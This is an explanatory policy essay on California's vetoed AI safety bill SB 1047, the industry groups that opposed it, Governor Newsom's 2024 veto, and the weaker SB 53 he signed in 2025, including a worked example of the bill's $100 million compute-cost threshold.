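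By the end of 2025, mass-casualty attacks using AI could still fairly be called "theoretical," but the capabilities that might contribute to them could not. The groups had treated the lack of past disasters as evidence about what models would be able to do. Anthropic's forecast proved more accurate, though much of the evidence for this came from Anthropic itself, which has an interest in presenting its models as powerful.

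Senator Scott Wiener said in the week of the vote that if opponents "really think the risks are fake", the bill should present no issue. This argument was clever but wrong, because a developer convinced that its model was harmless would still have had to pay for compliance and defend its judgement if the Attorney General disagreed. His office made a stronger point when the Assembly passed the bill, describing it as a "light touch" measure that would write into law the testing that large AI companies had already promised to do. CalMatters (2024) reported that major companies had by then made such promises to the White House and to governments in Germany, South Korea and the United Kingdom. A company that had promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities could object to the bill's paperwork or penalties, but it could not easily call the tests pointless.

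### The $100 million line

The groups' most technical objection concerned which models the bill covered. They complained that the Government Operations Agency could revise the definition of a covered model, which relied on the "average market prices of cloud compute", the going rate for rented computing power. Because large customers negotiate discounts and long contracts, the groups concluded that an average price would be "difficult to impossible" to determine, which would leave developers exposed to "regulatory whim".

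They left out that the agency could not change the $100 million figure, as Inside Global Tech noted, and so could not have brought cheap models under the law. The bill's full text, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, also specified the cost "as reasonably assessed by the developer". The developer could therefore have defended a reasonable estimate of its own if the Attorney General preferred another figure.

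Still, the choice of price could determine whether the bill applied. Suppose a developer trains a model with just over 10^26 operations, on chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second. These figures and the prices below are illustrative.

- The training takes 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.
- At $2 per chip-hour it costs about $139 million, and the bill covers the model.
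- At any price below about $1.44 it costs less than $100 million, and the bill does not.

A developer in this position could get different answers depending on whether it used advertised prices or the discounted prices that large customers pay. The bill did not say which to use, so the groups' objection on this point was reasonable.

If reasonable estimates of the price ran from $1 to $2 an hour, the uncertainty would affect only the narrow range of models trained with between 10^26 and about 1.44 × 10^26 operations. Models below that range would not meet the computing threshold regardless of cost, and models above it would have cost more than $100 million even at $1 an hour.

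Nobody was in that range in the summer of 2024. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) wrote in July that no existing model was large enough to be covered. The largest training run it knew of was for Google's Gemini Ultra, at an estimated 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold, though it expected models to cross the threshold within a year. Because such models are so expensive, probably a handful of developers at most would have been near the threshold at first. A developer in doubt could also have removed the uncertainty by complying.

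The objection would have become stronger as chips improved. On chips twice as fast, the same training run would take about 35 million chip-hours and cost only $69 million at $2 an hour. Cost would then decide which models the bill covered, and the same spread of prices would leave developers unsure whether it covered models trained with about 1.44 to 2.88 × 10^26 operations. By then, more companies might have been training models of that size. But legislators could have removed most of the problem with a small amendment naming a published price index, so this drafting flaw was a weak reason to veto the whole bill.

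### California's economy, Europe and CalCompute

The groups contrasted these "theoretical" harms with damage to California's economy that they called "all too real". But that damage was also a prediction, and they gave no estimate of what compliance would cost or how much investment the state would lose. Jeffrey Quesnelle, the founder of the AI company Nous Research, gave a more concrete example in the open letter, saying that his company had begun moving its offices out of California because of the bill. His example is evidence of how strongly some founders felt, but weaker evidence of the bill's likely effects, since moving offices would not in itself have ended a developer's duties.

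Wiener told CalMatters that the threat of departures was a "tired" argument. Opponents had made similar predictions in 2018, when California passed laws on data privacy and net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, and he said those predictions had not come true. The comparison supports his case only slightly, because neither law regulated how companies develop a technology. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and whistleblower, thought SB 1047 could show that regulation and innovation were compatible, but the veto left both his prediction and the opponents' untested.

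The groups cited Europe as a warning, blaming its weak technology sector on a series of laws that discouraged innovation. They noted that the EU official Gerard de Graaf had described SB 1047 as essential to aligning California's AI policy with Europe's. An expert interviewed by GZERO Media (2024) also thought the bill was much closer to the European approach than to anything in Washington.

The groups added that some of the bill's requirements went beyond the EU AI Act, but did not say which. They may have meant the annual independent audit, which the Act does not require of developers of general-purpose models. The Act is far broader in scope, however. It regulates many uses of AI, from hiring to credit scoring, and it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training exceeds 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of SB 1047's threshold, and the Act sets no minimum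 training cost. By Foley & Lardner's estimate, Gemini Ultra would have been well above the EU threshold but well below California's.

The letter's last complaint was that CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, had been "reduced to a mere feasibility study" and might never be built. This was largely fair, since the final bill only required a consortium to produce a plan, which would not have given researchers or startups access to computing power. But it was a weak argument for a veto, because a veto would also end the planning. In 2025, the California Legislature's *SB 53* returned to CalCompute and again assigned a consortium to develop a framework.

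## The veto of 29 September 2024 and what Newsom signed later

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom gave two main reasons for rejecting the bill. First, it regulated models by size and cost, which he said could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". Second, it did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, so a large system would have had to meet "stringent standards" even for "the most basic functions". He wanted any law to be based on evidence about what AI systems can do and to keep pace with the technology.

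### Newsom's reasons and Chamber of Progress's

Newsom shared Chamber of Progress's worry about holding back innovation, and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He also agreed with O'Boyle's March letter and the joint August letter that the state should look at how people use AI. He wrote that bad actors must face severe consequences, and that he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days.

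O'Boyle and the joint letter had dismissed the danger as speculative or theoretical, which was the argument Chamber of Progress had made most consistently since March. Newsom rejected it, writing that he disagreed with anyone who thought there was "no problem here to solve". He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he thought a California-only law might well be justified if Congress did nothing.

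Newsom's point about size does not appear in O'Boyle's March letter or in the joint letter. The eight groups had instead objected that developers could not reliably tell when they had crossed the $100 million threshold. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) came much closer in its letter of 6 September, complaining that the bill equated "model size to risk" and left cheaper, more efficient models "unchecked". It also said it might support a state bill the following year that built on the work of the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body that Newsom cited too. The resemblance does not prove that Newsom took the argument from CalChamber, and he was more willing than CalChamber to let California act without the federal government.

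There was good evidence that small models could be dangerous. Staff of the California Assembly's privacy committee later described a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered an AI system for designing drugs to generate toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. SB 1047 would not have covered a system like that. But extending the bill to small models would have brought in many more developers, including the startups and academics whom opponents said they wanted to protect. Newsom's wish for wider coverage was therefore hard to reconcile with his worry about innovation, and the gap in coverage was a better reason to pass an additional law than to veto SB 1047.

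Regulating AI by use makes sense for many risks, since a model needs more scrutiny when it helps diagnose patients than when it suggests recipes. This approach works less well for the harms in SB 1047, because someone who wants help with a pathogen can ask a chatbot in an ordinary setting. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the state cannot enforce limits on how people use unsafe systems once developers have built them. Newsom's remark about basic functions was also misleading, because the bill set standards only for guarding against critical harms from a model, not for its individual functions.

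The demand for evidence was reasonable, but the tests that the bill required would have supplied some.

### The pressure on Newsom

Newsom seems to have been undecided, or at least willing to look undecided, until well into September. In the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), he described standing backstage at a conference in mid-September while two leaders in the field argued over the bill. "Should I sign it, or should I not?" he recalled thinking. He also said the decision on a bill like this depended on "who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were. He was probably joking about how close the decision was, but if he was even partly serious, the joint letter had not settled the matter more than two weeks after Chamber of Progress released it.

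Newsom had leaned towards the industry's view of regulation for some time. CalChamber's letter cited his warning at a symposium in Berkeley earlier in the year that California could put itself in "a perilous position" if it over-regulated. At the September conference he said he wanted to maintain the state's "dominance" but also felt responsible for addressing the more extreme concerns about AI.

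Opposition from fellow Democrats probably made it easier for Newsom to veto a Democrat's bill, since he could hardly dismiss them as industry lobbyists. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, was among the eight members of Congress who had written to him in August. After the last major amendments, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published another letter, to the Speaker of the Assembly, in which they welcomed the changes but found "substantial problems" with the bill's basic design. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed". Lima-Strong (2025) wrote in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* that the concerns of Pelosi and other federal politicians had hurt the bill's prospects.

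Lofgren's arguments also fit the veto message better than Chamber of Progress's do. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she repeated a point from her earlier letters, that rules on AI risk should be "based on empirical data". Newsom made the same demand, but he did not adopt her other main point, that the federal government should handle the issue.

Business groups and companies also pressed Newsom. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for a veto on 22 August, calling the bill's requirements "premature". The National Venture Capital Association signed CalChamber's letter, and Andreessen Horowitz had been fighting the bill since before the summer amendments. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) listed Google, Meta and OpenAI as opponents. Brice (2024) described an "intense lobbying campaign by the tech industry" in *California's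 governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*.

The known sums of money are weak evidence of why Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The Los Angeles Times reported that Google and Meta together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying the state from January to June, but that spending covered dozens of other policies too, and the period ended more than two months before the bill reached Newsom. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to his campaign against being recalled from office. They included two founders of DoorDash, an early partner of Chamber of Progress. Newsom also had personal ties to the industry. Google's founders were guests at his wedding, and Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, is godfather to his eldest child. Industry leaders clearly had access to him, but none of this shows who, if anyone, persuaded him to veto the bill.

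The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill. Anthropic judged it good on balance, and Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, supported it with some hesitation. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that more than 125 actors, producers and other entertainment figures had signed a letter asking Newsom to sign the bill. Leaders of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA joined the appeal. According to *SB 1047 was vetoed, but public commentary now can assist*, an appeal to the bill's supporters, more than 4,000 people called the governor's office in September and over 7,000 signed a petition.

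Labour's support had limited influence on Newsom's technology decisions. The same weekend, he vetoed a bill that would have required human operators in heavy driverless trucks. The Teamsters union had sought the bill for a second year. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the state's labour federation, said Newsom's "favorite word is 'innovation'". Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor of SB 1047, blamed its failure on the "enduring power and influence" of the technology industry.

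No known account of the decision credits Chamber of Progress in particular. One of the two Los Angeles Times articles mentioned the group for releasing an AI-generated rock song with the line "veto the chains that hold us down". The other quoted O'Boyle, who did not think Newsom was "too close to the tech community" and said the governor knew how much the state budget depended on a healthy technology sector. That article also listed Meta, ByteDance, Amazon, Google and Apple as members, which confirms that Google was a partner in September 2024 and adds ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to the known backers.

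According to the same article, Chamber of Progress had also opposed Senate Bill 976, which limits "addictive feeds" for children on social media, and Newsom signed it that month. The politics of that bill were different, since it concerned harm to children and Newsom has four of his own. But it shows that he would sign a bill the group opposed when he wanted the policy, which is a reason to doubt that the group's opposition was enough to stop a bill.

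In its public response to the veto, CalChamber called the bill's restrictions "unworkable" (CalChamber, 2024). No statement by Chamber of Progress on the veto itself is known.

### The law Newsom signed a year later

After the veto, Wiener said that if the bill's failure led to "actual, tangible policy" it would be "a win in the long run", according to *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024). Newsom had meanwhile sought advice from a group of experts whose three leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who, as Brice noted, had opposed SB 1047. The group published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener revised his new bill, SB 53, to follow it more closely. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading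 artificial intelligence industry* (2025), from the Office of the Governor of California, presented it as a law that would both encourage innovation and protect the public.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train | Over 10^26 operations |
| Developers with the full duties | All developers of covered models | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
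| Harms | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage |
| Safety plan | Reasonable care required | Developer sets, publishes and follows its own plan |
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No equivalent ban |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
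| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
| Changes to thresholds | State agency could reset the computing thresholds | State agency may only recommend changes |

SB 53 kept the same computing threshold that Newsom had criticised. It also made company size matter more, since developers whose models exceed the threshold have much lighter duties if their revenue is below $500 million. A developer whose model falls below the threshold has none of the law's main duties, even if the model is dangerous.

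CalChamber repeated its objection in a joint submission with two other trade associations, arguing that small companies could build risky models too and giving the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. Newsom's experts had used the same example to warn against thresholds based on company size. According to a July analysis for the California Assembly, they were also unenthusiastic about computing thresholds, which they thought might work best "as an initial filter" for finding developers that deserved closer attention.

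If SB 1047's failure to cover small models had been decisive in 2024, Newsom would have had much the same reason to veto SB 53. He could answer that this gap matters less in a disclosure law, because publishing a safety plan gives the public less assurance than a legal duty to prevent disasters. SB 53 also requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. But SB 1047 had also provided for yearly updates, and the agency responsible could have changed the computing thresholds itself.

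The biggest change from SB 1047 was that SB 53 required less of developers. Under SB 53, a large developer must explain in a plan how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, publish a summary of its assessments when it releases a model, and send the state regular summaries of risks from models it uses internally. It must follow its plan, but it decides how strict to make it. The law does not require reasonable care or forbid the release of a risky model. Anthropic backed SB 53 more firmly than it had SB 1047 and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. Meta called the new law "a positive step".

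This is fairly strong but not conclusive evidence that the weight of the duties mattered more than how the bill selected models, because Newsom had spent a year promising a law and could cite an expert report. The industry also kept winning concessions. Committee staff listed changes made to SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, an increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million and the removal of audits that would have started in 2030.

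SB 53 also left out two features of SB 1047 that the joint letter had attacked. Developers do not have to estimate the average price of cloud computing, because the law uses company revenue instead of training cost. No agency can change the definition of a covered model on its own. Chamber of Progress was not necessarily responsible for either change, and committee staff associated the original revenue threshold with a proposal by Anthropic.

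SB 53 has lower penalties than SB 1047 but is easier to violate. For a model just over SB 1047's cost threshold, that bill's maximum first penalty would have been about ten times SB 53's, but it would have applied only after harm or an imminent threat. Under SB 53, a large developer can face a penalty for failing to publish a required document. CalChamber complained that a "possible paperwork error" could cost $1 million.

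### Chamber of Progress after the veto

Chamber of Progress also opposed SB 53. Assembly committee staff listed it as an outright opponent in their analysis of 11 September 2025. They listed CalChamber and TechNet, another technology trade association, as opposed unless Wiener amended the bill further. Of the eight groups behind the 2024 joint letter, only Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group were on the list.

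Staff cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments, and the California Senate Rules Committee (2025) had left Chamber of Progress off a list it verified two days earlier. Later reporting confirmed the group's opposition. Lima-Strong wrote that the group asked Newsom to veto the bill, and IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* quoted its complaint about "sweeping restrictions".

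That description is hard to reconcile with the final text, which mostly required large companies to publish and follow the kind of safety plans that several of them already had. Some of the most affected companies were less critical than Chamber of Progress. OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose the bill, and Meta had been one of the group's partners during the fight over SB 1047.

The group's opposition to a much weaker bill suggests that amendments like those Wiener made in 2024 were never likely to win its support. In the joint letter, the eight groups had already objected to any regulation of model development. Andreessen Horowitz, by then a partner of Chamber of Progress, made the same objection to SB 53. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, found some of the provisions thoughtful but criticised the law for "regulating how the technology is developed". Newsom had moved away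 from them on this point, and the law he signed regulates the companies that develop frontier models, regardless of how their customers use the models.

California took up AI auditing again in September 2026 with two laws on independent audits, SB 813 and AB 1405. Chamber of Progress's position on them has not been established.
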